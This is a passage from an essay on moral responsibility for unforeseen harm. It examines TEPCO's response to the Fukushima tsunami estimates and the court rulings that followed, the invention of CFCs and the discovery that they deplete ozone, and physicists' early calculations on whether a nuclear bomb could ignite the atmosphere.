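There were good reasons for doubt. Before publication, the government's own disaster-prevention officials objected that the evidence was too thin to justify heavy spending, and they had a caution added to the foreword. In March 2003 the committee graded its confidence in both the location and the probability C, or "somewhat low", on a scale from A to D. The Japan Society of Civil Engineers' method for calculating tsunamis at nuclear plants, published in February 2002, included no tsunami source off Fukushima. But when the society surveyed experts in 2004, the seismologists gave an average weight of 0.6 to the view that such an earthquake could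 happen anywhere along the trench, and 0.4 to the view that it could not happen off Fukushima.

TEPCO did little to settle the matter. In August 2002 the nuclear regulator asked it to find out the basis for the assessment. The company consulted one committee member, who reported having objected to the conclusion, and the regulator accepted the company's explanation. In 2006 the regulator told all operators to recheck their plants against tsunamis that were extremely rare but possible. That instruction led to the 2008 estimate, in which a TEPCO affiliate calculated the waves that an earthquake like the one in 1896 would cause if it struck off Fukushima.

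A later Tokyo High Court judgment, published on the Courts in Japan website, describes the meeting of 10 June 2008. The engineers told Muto that a wall alone would have to be about 10 metres high to keep the water out, on ground already 10 metres above sea level. The 15.7-metre estimate astonished everyone who had not heard it before. One engineer admitted that there was no positive seismological reason to expect an earthquake like the one in 1896 off Fukushima, but said that nobody could rule it out and that the experts who would review TEPCO's safety checks wanted it included. Two other nuclear operators were already planning on that basis. In July Muto decided to ask the Society of Civil Engineers to study the assessment, and the plant kept running without new defences. TEPCO reported the estimate to the regulator on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami.

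A tsunami that flooded the site was therefore a known unknown for TEPCO's nuclear managers. The earthquake itself is a harder case, because the committee had not considered that several sections of the fault could break together. They broke along about 450 kilometres, releasing more than 20 times the energy of the earthquake that the committee had described. The American geophysicist Robert McCaffrey had argued in 2008 that the historical record was too short to rule out a magnitude 9 earthquake anywhere one plate slides under another. He had therefore raised the possibility of such an earthquake, but too late and too generally to give an engineer a wave height.

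### Two inquiries

In July 2012 parliament's commission, chaired by the medical scientist Kiyoshi Kurokawa, called the accident "manmade" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. It found that TEPCO and the regulators had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power. The commission attributed the decisions to the organisations and the regulatory system, not to any individual's incompetence. In his preface, however, Kurokawa traced the causes to Japanese habits such as obedience and reluctance to question authority, and added that other Japanese people in the same posts might well have done the same. The political scientist Gerald Curtis objected that blaming culture excuses the people responsible. He had a point, because the engineers who took their figures to Muto came from the same culture.

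The government's committee, under the engineer Yotaro Hatamura, reported later that month. It had said from the start that it would not pursue anyone's personal responsibility, but its account is the more useful one for judging blame. It distinguished two meanings of *soteigai*. An event may be beyond what the most advanced science could predict, or it may fall outside a line that planners drew because they could not afford to prepare for everything. The committee put the tsunami in the second group. That seems right for a wave that flooded the site, though less clearly so for an earthquake of magnitude 9. Planners can be asked why they drew the line where they did, and whether they reconsidered it when the evidence changed.

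In June 2012, TEPCO's internal inquiry maintained that the tsunami exceeded anything the company could have expected. In October, a reform group within the company conceded that TEPCO could have prepared better, and that staff had feared that admitting the need for stronger precautions would bring demands to shut the plant down. This resembles what Moody-Adams calls affected ignorance, since the company had something to lose by finding out about the risk.

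### One record, several verdicts

Japanese courts have spent more than a decade judging this record, and the outcome has depended heavily on what the accusers had to prove.

| Case | What the accusers had to show | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Residents against TEPCO | That the accident harmed them | TEPCO pays |
| Residents against the state | That the regulator acted unreasonably and thereby caused the accident | State not liable (Supreme Court, June 2022) |
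| Shareholders against former executives | That they breached their duty to the company and thereby caused its losses | 13.321 trillion yen (July 2022), overturned in June 2025 |
| Prosecution of former executives | Beyond reasonable doubt, that they could have foreseen the flood and had to prevent it | Acquittals in 2019 and 2023, upheld in March 2025 |

Residents have the easiest case to prove, because Japan's nuclear compensation law makes operators strictly liable. In September 2026 the Osaka District Court ordered TEPCO to pay about 90 million yen to 103 people, regardless of any negligence (Jiji Press, *Osaka Court Orders TEPCO to Pay 90 M. Yen for Nuclear Evacuations*, 2026). On 28 October the Tokyo District Court awarded 212 others more than 63 million yen in total (Caixin, *福岛核事故15年后东电公司再遭判赔 废炉作业仍棘手*, 2026). Both courts rejected the claims against the state. A group of 176 evacuees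 had already dropped their claims against the state in August, when they settled with TEPCO and received an apology (The Japan Times, *Evacuees from Fukushima nuclear meltdown reach settlement with Tepco*, 2026).

Judges also considered fault, even though liability was strict. In October 2017 a court in Fukushima held that both the state and TEPCO should have foreseen a tsunami of up to 15.7 metres, according to The Japan Times' *Government, Tepco ordered to pay ¥500 million in damages for Fukushima disaster* (2017). In his talk *原発をめぐる裁判の現状と函館市* (2022), Yuichi Kaido, a lawyer who has spent years on these cases, lists seven judgments from 2017 to 2021 that condemned TEPCO's negligence on the same evidence as the criminal trial.

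That trial concerned the deaths of 44 patients during the evacuation and injuries to 13 people. It took place only because a panel of citizens overruled prosecutors, who had declined to bring charges. The criminal-law scholar Masahide Maeda (2023), in *東電原発事故刑事控訴審*, considered the case borderline. The defendants were Muto, his superior Ichiro Takekuro and the former chairman Tsunehisa Katsumata, who died in October 2024, before the final ruling.

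### How credible must a warning be?

The shareholders won in 2022 because the Tokyo District Court trusted the 2002 assessment. The Asahi Shimbun's *'Angry' court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs' inaction* (2022) reports that the judges gave it considerable scientific weight because the country's leading researchers had compiled it, and held that nuclear operators must prevent an accident even if the possibility is remote. They called the decision to put off precautions "extremely irrational and unforgivable" (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Ex-TEPCO execs found liable for failing to prevent Fukushima nuclear crisis*). The 13.321 trillion yen award covered the cost of dismantling the plant, compensating victims and removing contamination.

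The Tokyo High Court reversed the award in June 2025, holding that the executives could not have foreseen the tsunami well enough to have a duty to act. It still thought they bore a heavy "social responsibility", a phrase that Greens Japan's *東電株主代表訴訟・控訴審の株主敗訴* (2025) quotes in protest. According to a MarketBeat news story, the shareholders' lawyer Hiroyuki Kawai replied that on this reasoning nobody could ever be liable, because earthquakes and tsunamis still cannot be reliably predicted.

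The criminal judges had reasoned similarly in the Supreme Court of Japan's *業務上過失致死傷被告事件* (2025). They thought the executives did not have information that would make them recognise a "realistic possibility" of a flood, because the committee had offered little positive evidence for its view and had rated its own confidence low, and other authorities had not fully adopted the view.

The standard was so high partly because of the remedy the prosecution chose. It did not try to prove that a sea wall could have been finished by 2011, so the question became whether the executives were obliged to shut the plant down. The High Court, whose ruling the Supreme Court upheld, considered a shutdown a grave step for a company with a legal duty to supply electricity. In 2008 TEPCO's two Fukushima plants generated about 23 per cent of the electricity used in its region, so a manager would have needed strong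 reasons to shut them down.

This reasoning is sound, but it also means that a less burdensome precaution needs a less credible warning. A warning too weak to justify a shutdown may still be strong enough to require watertight doors, and an even weaker one could require managers to make a telephone call. Justice Koichi Kusano made this point in a separate opinion. He agreed with the acquittals but argued that TEPCO had a duty to report the 2008 estimate promptly and had neglected it for more than two years and ten months. He thought the executives might have faced a criminal case on that basis, but nobody had charged them with it.

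Doubt about a warning is a poor reason to disregard it, as a rough calculation shows. An earthquake like that of 1896 breaks about 200 kilometres of a zone roughly 800 kilometres long, so on the committee's figures one would strike any given stretch about every 530 years. If managers give the committee's theory the 0.6 weight that seismologists gave it, the yearly chance off Fukushima falls from 1 in 530 to about 1 in 890. Even with a weight of 0.1, the chance is about 1 in 5,300. That is still more frequent than the International Atomic Energy Agency's objective for severe core damage at existing reactors, which was no more than about once in 10,000 years of operation.

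This calculation exaggerates the danger to the plant, since not every such earthquake would send the worst possible wave there. In 2004 TEPCO's affiliate gave the committee's theory a weight of one half and estimated the yearly chance of a 10-metre wave at Unit 4 as slightly below 1 in 100,000, though the Tokyo High Court noted that such methods were not yet ready for practical use. That estimate makes waiting look much more defensible. But a dispute over whether the theory's weight should be 0.6 or 0.4 changes the risk by less than a factor of two. A court that ignores a warning unless it is reliable enough treats a halved risk as zero.

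Muto did respond to the warning by sending it to a professional body for study. This would have been a reasonable way to investigate if the reactors had been safe in the meantime. But TEPCO let the study replace precautions for nearly three years, and the body Muto chose had already published the method that left Fukushima out.

### Would acting on it have helped?

In June 2022 the Supreme Court ruled for the state by three votes to one, without settling whether the regulator should have foreseen the flood. The majority asked what would have happened if the regulator had ordered TEPCO to act. Engineers at the time protected plants by keeping the sea off the site, so TEPCO would probably have built a wall against the estimated tsunami, mainly on the south-east side. The real tsunami would probably have come over or around it. The majority therefore could not find that an order would have prevented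 the accident.

Justice Mamoru Miura dissented. He accepted that the wall might have failed but thought that TEPCO would also have had to make the rooms housing the emergency power systems watertight, at least while it built the wall. Waterproofing would have taken much less time than building the wall. The outer walls of the main buildings withstood the water in 2011, even though the doors and openings had almost no waterproofing, so he concluded that proper seals would probably have saved the power supply.

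Justice Hiroyuki Kanno, from the majority, answered that no expert seemed to have seriously proposed this before the accident and that the idea came from hindsight. Miura replied that experts could hardly have discussed how to deal with an estimate that TEPCO had not published. Miura's argument seems stronger. After a storm flooded the Blayais nuclear plant in France in 1999, its operator raised the sea defences and sealed openings through which water had entered. The Japanese regulator had received reports of flooding at foreign plants.

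Miura also argued that TEPCO should have prepared for water on the site even if it built a wall as high as the estimate required. The estimate was five times as high as the tsunami that the plant's designers had assumed, and he took this as evidence that all such estimates, including the new one, could be wrong. He did not expect the company to have foreseen a magnitude 9 earthquake, but he objected that it knew its list of possible tsunamis was poor, much as Nadia knew that her list of hazards was, and that watertight rooms guard against waves nobody has thought of.

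Kusano, who had joined the majority, wondered whether the state should be liable if its inaction would have led to a similar accident in the smaller tsunami it could have foreseen. This resembles the reasoning in the Edinburgh lamp case, where it was enough that the kind of harm was foreseeable. He went through the plant unit by unit and concluded that the smaller wave would probably not have caused a disaster. But he was horrified to find that this depended partly on luck. Unit 4's fuel happened to be in its storage pool that day, and Unit 3 was drawing its power through Unit 2.

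Kusano's 2025 argument about reporting avoids the problem of the wall. Reactors in Japan had to stop for inspection at least every 13 months and could not restart until they met the technical standards. If TEPCO had reported the estimate in 2008 and the regulator had promptly ordered precautions, all the reactors on the low ground would have been idle by March 2011, and the tsunami might have done far less harm however high it was. Kusano admitted that the regulator might not have given the order. That doubt is fair, since the regulator had easily accepted TEPCO's explanation in 2002, but it is a poor excuse for TEPCO, which withheld the figure from the regulator.

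## CFCs and the ozone layer: what inventors owe for harm nobody foresaw

TEPCO's managers had a warning that included a specific figure. The people who introduced chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) around 1930 had no such warning, and more than forty years passed before anyone worked out that the gases could destroy ozone. Like Nadia's seat covers, CFCs had passed every test their makers thought of. Manufacturers used these compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. The gas that escaped drifted up to the stratosphere, the layer between about 15 and 50 kilometres above the ground, and destroyed ozone there, which blocks most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light.

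### A safe gas for the kitchen

Early refrigerators used gases such as ethylene, which is flammable, and sulphur dioxide, which is poisonous. General Motors, which also made refrigerators, asked Thomas Midgley to find something better. In *Twice in a Lifetime*, a radio talk, the company's head of research, Charles Kettering, recalled that the new gas must not burn, poison or irritate anyone, and should be cheap. Midgley, a mechanical engineer by training (National Academy of Sciences memoir, 2024), worked with a chemist, Albert Henne. They tested each candidate for boiling point, flammability and toxicity, according to the magazine Invention & Technology.

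They were lucky at the start. According to Salem Press, a reference publisher, Midgley had bought several bottles of a chemical needed to make the gas and happened to use the only pure one first. The others would have given off toxic fumes and killed the test animals, and he might well have dropped the idea. In 1930 he demonstrated the gas to the American Chemical Society by breathing it in and putting out a candle with it.

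Scientists already knew about the ozone layer, but no one connected research on ozone with refrigerators. Walter Hartley had proposed in 1880 that ozone was the atmosphere's absorber of ultraviolet light, according to NASA's *History of the study of atmospheric ozone*. A University at Albany timeline dates Gordon Dobson's regular measurements of the layer from 1924 and Sydney Chapman's explanation of its existence to 1930, the year Midgley and Henne published their findings. In 1934 the British chemist Ronald Norrish was studying how chlorine and light together break down ozone in the laboratory.

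Midgley could have asked where the gas goes when a refrigerator leaks, since that question takes no special concept. But I doubt the answer would have alarmed him. No instrument of the time could detect CFCs in the open air, and a chemist would probably have concluded that a few tons of an unreactive gas would become too dilute to matter. His job was to protect the people who lived with the appliance, and he did it thoroughly. His earlier invention, leaded petrol, was different because doctors already knew that lead was a poison. For CFCs, he seems to me blameless on every account of blame discussed so far.

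Thomas Midgley was looking for a gas that reacts with almost nothing, and this lack of reactivity is why CFCs last long enough to reach the ozone layer.

The case for asking where CFCs ended up grew stronger as more of them were made. During the Second World War, according to the National Academy of Sciences memoir, their use in dispersing insect repellents had such priority that refrigerator makers generally could not get them. Household spray cans followed, and by the early 1970s manufacturers and their customers were releasing about a million tons of CFCs a year. Midgley had died in 1944, so the duty to ask had passed to the manufacturers.

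### "No conceivable hazard"

The British scientist James Lovelock had invented a detector sensitive enough to find CFCs in ordinary air. He took it on a voyage from England to Antarctica in 1971 and 1972 and found one of the gases, CFC-11, in every sample. Rowland (1995) points out in *Nobel Lecture in Chemistry* that the total amount in the atmosphere was roughly equal to everything factories had ever made, which meant that almost none of it was disappearing.

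Lovelock published his measurements in 1973. He wrote that the compounds were unusually stable and might therefore accumulate, and that their presence "constitutes no conceivable hazard". Crutzen and Brauch (2016) quote the passage in *Paul J. Crutzen*, which includes the Dutch chemist's account of his own career. The remark made Crutzen curious about where the gases ended up. In 1970 he had shown that small amounts of nitrogen oxides can damage the ozone layer, and scientists were already arguing over whether exhaust from supersonic airliners would do so. Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone worked out a similar chain of reactions for chlorine in 1973, while thinking about volcanoes and the space shuttle.

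So Lovelock had less of an excuse than Midgley, because he could have discovered the question, perhaps by writing to someone who studied the stratosphere. But he didn't make or sell CFCs, and a scientist who publishes a measurement has no general duty to investigate everything that might follow from it. He was wrong, though, to offer reassurance. Calling a hazard inconceivable implies that one has looked for hazards, and he had not. According to Wikipedia, he has since explained that he meant "no conceivable toxic hazard", which would have limited the claim to the kind of danger Midgley had tested for.

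The remark did little damage, because other people took up the question almost at once, using his data. According to SourceWatch's hostile profile *James Lovelock*, he calls the remark a "gratuitous blunder" in his autobiography and recalls appearing as the industry's main witness at a congressional hearing in 1974. By then the danger was a known unknown, so his testimony has to be judged as an answer to a question, like Ruth's estimate for the hillside.

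### Where the gas ends up

In 1973 Sherwood Rowland, a chemist at the University of California, Irvine, asked the US Atomic Energy Commission to let him spend part of his grant on finding out what eventually happens to CFC-11. Mario Molina, who had just joined him, chose the problem from several options. Neither had much experience in atmospheric chemistry, and they didn't set out to find a danger.

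Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland began by ruling out the usual ways gases leave the lower atmosphere. Sunlight breaks up coloured gases, but CFCs are colourless. Rain washes out gases that dissolve in water, but CFCs hardly dissolve. Most other compounds contain hydrogen, which lets reactive molecules in the air attack them, but the common CFCs contain none. CFCs therefore stay in the air for decades, until they drift above most of the ozone, to 25 or 30 kilometres. The ultraviolet light there is strong enough to knock a chlorine atom off the molecule.

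The chlorine atom (Cl) takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule (O₃), leaving ordinary oxygen (O₂) and chlorine monoxide (ClO). The chlorine monoxide then meets a loose oxygen atom, which would otherwise have helped to form new ozone:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of this unchanged, and it destroys about 100,000 ozone molecules before some other reaction stops it. At a million tons of CFCs a year, that turned a scientific curiosity into a global problem. Molina and Rowland published their paper in June 1974.

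Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, both newcomers to atmospheric chemistry, took some months to work out that CFCs could destroy ozone, using reaction rates that other chemists had already measured. That makes it hard to excuse the companies that sold CFCs and employed hundreds of chemists. In 1972 DuPont, the largest producer, invited other manufacturers to discuss what became of their gases, and the industry began funding research, first on plants and smog. The manufacturers had asked a good broad question, which is more than Thomas Midgley did when he invented CFCs. But they started looking for the answer near the ground rather than in the stratosphere.

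### The hole that the models missed

Molina and Rowland's theory predicted a slow loss of ozone high in the stratosphere. In September 1974 Crutzen calculated that continued CFC use at that year's rate might destroy up to about 40 per cent of the ozone near an altitude of 40 kilometres. This would be a much smaller share of all ozone, since about 80 per cent of it lies below 30 kilometres.

In May 1985 Joe Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that average October ozone over their station at Halley Bay had fallen from between 300 and 320 Dobson units in the 1960s to below 200 in 1984. Dobson units are the standard measure of ozone. Most of the loss was in the lower stratosphere, where the reactions then known to destroy ozone are very slow because free oxygen atoms are scarce.

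The missing steps take place on the surface of cloud particles. Chlorine in the stratosphere usually sits in two harmless compounds, hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate. During the Antarctic winter the air is trapped in darkness and cools to around −80°C, and clouds of ice and frozen nitric acid form. On their surfaces the two compounds react:

HCl + ClONO₂ → Cl₂ + HNO₃

When the sun returns in spring, it splits the Cl₂ into chlorine atoms, which react with ozone and become ClO. Normally nitrogen dioxide would bind the ClO, but the clouds have taken up the nitrogen as nitric acid. Two ClO molecules can then combine, and sunlight splits the pair into oxygen and two chlorine atoms. This frees the chlorine without requiring single oxygen atoms. Because two ClO molecules must combine, doubling the amount of ClO makes this step four times as fast.

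In late 1985, some scientists still had other credible explanations for the ozone loss, according to RealClimate, a blog by climate scientists. One was that natural changes in air movement had caused it. The best evidence against these explanations came from an aircraft that flew into the polar air on 23 August 1987 and found a lot of chlorine monoxide (ClO) but nearly normal ozone. By 16 September, after the sun had returned, about two-thirds of the ozone was gone.

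The atmospheric chemist Jos Lelieveld is a little too generous when he writes, in his foreword to Crutzen's book, that no one could have anticipated such a loss. In 1975 Crutzen and two colleagues had considered whether a related reaction, which also ties up nitrogen, takes place on the surfaces of particles in the stratosphere. Laboratory measurements suggested that it was too slow to matter, but they were grossly wrong. Crutzen concluded that having no measurements is better than having bad ones. Still, I know of no one who had connected the clouds, the trapped air and the returning sun.

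Crutzen also thought the world had been lucky. Bromine, a close chemical relative of chlorine, stays mostly in its destructive form without any help from clouds, and atom for atom it is almost a hundred times as dangerous to ozone. If industry had developed bromine compounds instead of CFCs, he wrote, a catastrophic ozone hole would have formed everywhere and in all seasons during the 1970s, probably before chemists knew enough to identify the cause. He was speculating only about what would have sold, and companies did make such bromine gases, called halons, for fire extinguishers. Midgley's tests for flammability and toxicity would not have shown him which element to avoid.

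### After the warning

From June 1974 the manufacturers could no longer say that nobody had asked whether CFCs damaged the ozone layer. After a Swedish newspaper reported a lecture in which Crutzen mentioned the theory, representatives of the German chemical company Hoechst came to see him. In 1975 two research groups sent containers up on balloons and found that the concentration of CFC-11 fell with height as Molina and Rowland had calculated.

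Two reviews disagree about how quickly the world responded. *The Precautionary Principle and the Environment* (2021) has the words "immediate global response" in its subtitle, while Mégie (2006) stresses that the problem emerged in the early 1970s and international rules came only in the mid-1980s. Both have a point. *How the Montreal Protocol Applied The Age-Old Philosophy of the Precautionary Principle* (Morris, 2021) describes how lawyers petitioned the US Environmental Protection Agency to act long before the science was certain. By the end of the 1970s, the United States, Canada, Sweden and Norway had restricted CFCs in spray cans. But sales continued in other countries and for all other uses, and the Montreal Protocol of 1987 required only a 50 per cent cut in production by the end of the century.

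DuPont promised in 1974 to stop making CFCs if credible evidence showed they threatened health. It announced a phase-out in March 1988, after an international panel reported ozone losses over North America, Europe, the Soviet Union and Japan. Rowland also dates the producers' change of attitude to the findings over Antarctica and the northern countries.

The promise was a poor rule for these gases, though it sounds responsible. CFC-11 lasts about 50 years in the atmosphere and CFC-12 about 100, so anyone who waits to see the damage has already committed the world to decades more of it. The concentration of CFC-11 in the northern hemisphere rose from 170 parts per trillion in 1979 to 250 in 1987, so about a third of the 1987 concentration had built up in those eight years.

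As with the tsunami estimate, the strength of the evidence needed to justify a precaution depended on how much people would lose by taking it. Refrigeration preserves food and vaccines, and in 1975 a company could reasonably have asked for more research before giving up the only safe refrigerant. Waiting ten years to take CFCs out of deodorant is much harder to defend, because people could use a pump or a stick. The companies can fairly say that no one had told them about the Antarctic clouds. But the hole was the kind of harm they had been warned about, a loss of ozone caused by chlorine from their product, and the precautions the warning called for would have made it smaller.

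A product that has had one unexpected effect may have others. In 1975 the climate scientist Veerabhadran Ramanathan pointed out that CFCs are also powerful greenhouse gases.

### Debts without blame

That leaves Midgley, and the manufacturers before anyone could have expected them to know that CFCs damage the ozone layer. The development-risk defence might free them from strict liability in court, but philosophers have asked whether they still owe something.

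Tony Honoré, a legal philosopher, argued in *Responsibility and Luck* (1988) that people are responsible for the harm they cause even when they could not have foreseen it. We take credit for what goes well, although luck has a part in it, so we should also accept responsibility when things go badly. He compared acting to placing a bet. Nobody can avoid betting, but a person of ordinary abilities wins more often than he loses, so the arrangement is fair as long as it is impartial and everyone shares in both the gains and the losses. He added that we would hardly be persons with a history of our own if none of the results of our actions counted as ours. Honoré did not think that this alone justifies a legal order to pay, which also requires something like fault or an unusually risky activity.

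David Miller uses the term "outcome responsibility" more narrowly. In *National Responsibility and Global Justice* (2007) he applies it only to results that a reasonable person could have foreseen, so Midgley would not bear it for the ozone hole. But Miller also describes remedial responsibility, the duty to put a bad situation right. People may have this duty because they caused the situation, gained from it, or are able to help.

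One objection is that this makes people answer for bad luck. A rival of Midgley's who ran the same tests with the same care on a gas that turned out to be harmless would have acted no better than he did. If the rival owes nothing, then what Midgley owes depends on how chlorine behaves at an altitude of 30 kilometres. In Crutzen's scenario, where industry used bromine compounds instead, he would owe many times more for the same laboratory work. The bet also seems unfair, because Midgley stood to gain a salary and some medals, and no sane person would risk the ozone layer for those. If he must answer for unsuspected harm, he should also get credit for everyone his gas saved from being poisoned by a leaking refrigerator.

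I think this succeeds as an objection to thinking worse of Midgley, and also to ruining him. It doesn't show that the victims should bear the loss. People who get skin cancer are unlucky too, and many of them never chose to take the risk. About 95 per cent of CFC-11 came from the northern hemisphere, but the worst ozone loss was in the far south. Someone in southern Chile who hardly ever bought a spray can has a much better claim to be spared the harm than the shareholders who profited.

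It is also hard to say whose bet it was, because the customers who used the spray cans caused the damage too. Miller's other grounds help, since the companies and the rich countries gained most and could best afford to repair the damage. On that basis the debt falls on General Motors, DuPont and the buyers of cheap refrigeration, roughly in proportion to how much they gained, and very little of it falls on Midgley.

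### The lorry driver

Paying for the harm doesn't settle how Midgley ought to have felt. In *Moral Luck* (1976), Bernard Williams imagines a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Any onlooker will regret the death, but the driver will regret it in a way an onlooker can't, because he caused it. Williams calls this agent-regret. The driver's friends will rightly tell him that he isn't to blame, but they would have doubts about him if he agreed too readily. He may want to do something for the family, even if it can only be a gesture.

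Susan Wolf responded in *The Moral of Moral Luck* (2001) with the example of two equally reckless drivers, only one of whom hits and kills a child. She holds that they are equally to blame, but that something would be wrong with the driver who killed the child if he felt no worse than the other. She explains this by describing a virtue, for which we have no name, of taking responsibility for one's actions and their consequences without being too exact about where one's fault stops. She compares it to generosity, which also goes beyond what others can demand.

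This seems the best answer to the complaint about luck. Nobody is entitled to reproach the blameless inventor, but he would still be less admirable if he didn't care about the harm his invention caused.

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies current AI, has talked about his own work in similar terms. *Hinton Says He Feels A Bit of Regret but Not Guilt* (Sun, 2025) reports a December 2025 interview in which he distinguished two kinds of regret. Guilty regret is for something you knew was wrong when you did it, and he says he has none. He does regret "a bit" that AI is arriving faster than he expected, perhaps too fast for people to learn how to live with it. He said he would do the same again with the same knowledge.

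Hinton's definition of guilt is the strict one that Zimmerman defends, which leaves out negligence. He comes closer to describing negligence in the Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton* (2024), where he says he wishes he had thought sooner about machines more intelligent than people, and mentions that Alan Turing had raised the matter in the early 1950s. Midgley's position was different because nobody had raised the matter of CFCs.

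The Daily Beast's *‘Godfather of AI’ Who Regretted His Life’s Work Wins Nobel Prize* reports that Hinton has also consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done it. He told Sun's interviewer that without him the field might have developed "a week or two" later. He may be right about the delay, but it would be odd for Williams's driver to take comfort in the thought that another lorry was coming. Every contributor to a large field can offer Hinton's excuse, even though their combined work produced the field.

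### What Midgley would have owed at 85

Midgley would have been 85 when Molina and Rowland's paper appeared. If he had lived to read it, he would have owed the public a warning, because the people who make and buy an invention take its inventor's word seriously. That duty would not have depended on luck, since keeping quiet once he knew would have been a new act.

Withdrawing CFCs would have been up to the companies, since the inventor could not have recalled the cans himself. The companies' duty also starts when they learn of the harm, and it applies first to the uses that people can most easily do without. Governments eventually tightened the rules in this way. In 1990 they agreed to end CFC production by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline for industrial countries to the start of 1996.

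Nobody can repair the damage, because the gas has spread through the whole atmosphere and cannot be collected. Rowland expected the Antarctic losses to go on until at least the middle of the 21st century. People can still pay, and under the treaty richer countries have contributed since the early 1990s to a fund that helps poorer ones replace CFCs. This is close to what Miller's grounds would suggest, except that the money comes from taxpayers instead of the producers.

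An apology usually admits fault, so one from Midgley would have been either untrue or a different kind of apology. He could have said that he invented the gas and was sorry for what it had done, much as a lorry driver who ran over a child through no fault of his own might apologise to the parents. Lovelock did have a claim to retract, and he did so by calling it a "gratuitous blunder." The companies that kept filling deodorant cans with CFCs after 1974 owe an apology that admits fault.

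## Nuclear weapons: the catastrophes physicists asked about and those they missed

Three years before they had an atomic bomb to test, physicists asked whether one might destroy all life on earth. Yet in 1954 physicists were badly wrong about one ingredient of a hydrogen bomb, and for more than 35 years after Hiroshima hardly anyone asked what the smoke from burning cities would do to the climate. Unlike Midgley, who had no reason to connect refrigerators with the stratosphere, the bomb designers knew that they were making something extremely dangerous, and governments paid them to predict what it would do.

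### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

In 1941 Enrico Fermi suggested to Edward Teller that a fission bomb, which splits heavy atoms, might be hot enough to make deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, fuse and release even more energy. The next major step was a meeting of theorists at Berkeley in July 1942, according to *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023). Teller worried that a bomb that could ignite deuterium might also ignite the nitrogen that makes up most of the air.

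Thinking of this risk did not take exceptional imagination. Arthur Eddington had argued in the 1920s that fusion powers the stars, and in 1939 Hans Bethe, who was also at Berkeley, had worked out the main reactions in the sun (Nautilus, *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, 2023). Even a layman, Hitler's armaments minister Albert Speer, thought to ask Werner Heisenberg whether a chain reaction might continue without limit. Speer did not get a definite answer, according to a passage from his memoirs in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*.

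Fusion can spread through the air in this way only if it heats the air faster than radiation cools it. Nitrogen nuclei repel each other because they are all positively charged. In hot enough air, some collide hard enough to fuse, and the fragments heat the air around them. But the heat also speeds up electrons, which give off X-rays as they swerve past nuclei. These X-rays carry energy away because the air is so transparent to them.

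Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the calculation in August 1946, in a Los Alamos report numbered LA-602. For each nitrogen nucleus, the rate of heating is roughly

heating = ½ n ⟨σv⟩ Q

Here n is the number of nitrogen nuclei in a cubic centimetre of air and Q is the energy that one fusion releases. σ is the size of the target that one nucleus presents to another, v is the speed at which they approach each other, and the brackets mean an average over all collisions at a given temperature. The three physicists divided the rate of cooling by the rate of heating and called the result the safety factor; if it is above 1, the fire goes out.

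Nobody had measured the reaction cross-section σ for nitrogen, so the physicists deliberately overestimated the danger. They assumed that any two nuclei that collided hard enough to overcome their repulsion would fuse, and that every fusion would release 17.7 million electronvolts, more than most of the likely reactions would give. (Later measurements suggest σ is probably less than half the value they used.) Even with these assumptions, the lowest safety factor they calculated was 1.6, at a little over 100 billion degrees.

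Although the factor was only 1.6, no bomb could have come near that temperature in the open air. To keep the energy of the fragments from leaking away, a bomb would have had to heat a ball of air 57 metres in radius. On the report's figures, that would take more than a thousand tonnes of bomb material, even if all of it burned and all its energy went into the air. The physicists thought that at most 1 per cent would. The first atomic bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium. In a ball of air that large, the X-rays would also collide with electrons on their way out and carry off even more energy.

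The three physicists still admitted a "distant probability" that some more complicated kind of burning might sustain itself. They wrote that the complexity of their argument and the lack of experiments made further work "highly desirable". This was thirteen months after Trinity, the first bomb test. Konopinski and Teller had apparently written an earlier report in 1943, so they probably had the main argument before the test. But Teller told Fermi in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at Trinity than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because in July they had been extrapolating further from known facts. When the flash at Trinity lasted longer than he expected, James Conant, a senior administrator of the project, thought for a moment that the atmosphere had caught fire.

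In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, of the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, published the more thorough study that LA-602 had called for. They found that neither the air nor the oceans could sustain such a reaction under any circumstances. Even if the sea had twenty times as much deuterium, igniting it would take a bomb of 20 million megatons.

So people raised the question in time, and the physicists who were creating the danger took on the duty to investigate it and got the right answer. No other danger discussed so far received such early and careful attention from its creators. If they had never thought to ask, they would have deserved blame, since they knew how stars burn and were trying to copy the process.

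### "Three in a million"

Robert Oppenheimer, who was leading the work on the bomb's design, travelled to Michigan to tell Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the project, about the danger in person. The public heard about it in 1959, when the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Compton in a Sunday newspaper supplement. According to Buck, Compton had decided to stop the project if the chance of vaporising the earth was more than about three in a million, and the calculated figure was slightly less.

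LA-602 contains no probability of ignition and no basis for deriving one. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, reports that he contacted Bethe in 2000 about Compton's figure. Bethe thought Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and called it far too large. When the radiation physicist Horace Dudley repeated the figure in 1975, Bethe replied that ignition was impossible, not a matter of probabilities.

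It is less clear whether Compton gave that number. Nautilus notes that many of his remarks in the interview repeat his 1956 memoir almost word for word, which raises doubts about how much of an interview took place. The memoir also set a stricter condition, that nobody should make the bombs without a firm and reliable conclusion that they could not explode the air or the sea. Kent infers that Compton probably did give the number, because he never corrected Buck even though the article made him look like a man who had gambled with everybody's life. He may only have wanted a number that sounded tiny.

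A three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone is a serious risk. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so it amounts to nearly 7,000 expected deaths, not counting people who would have been born later. Kent calculates that official limits on radiation risk would imply accepting a chance of human extinction no higher than about one in 10¹⁵ a year, even for people who place no value on future generations. He would like experts with no stake in an experiment to help settle the acceptable risk in advance.

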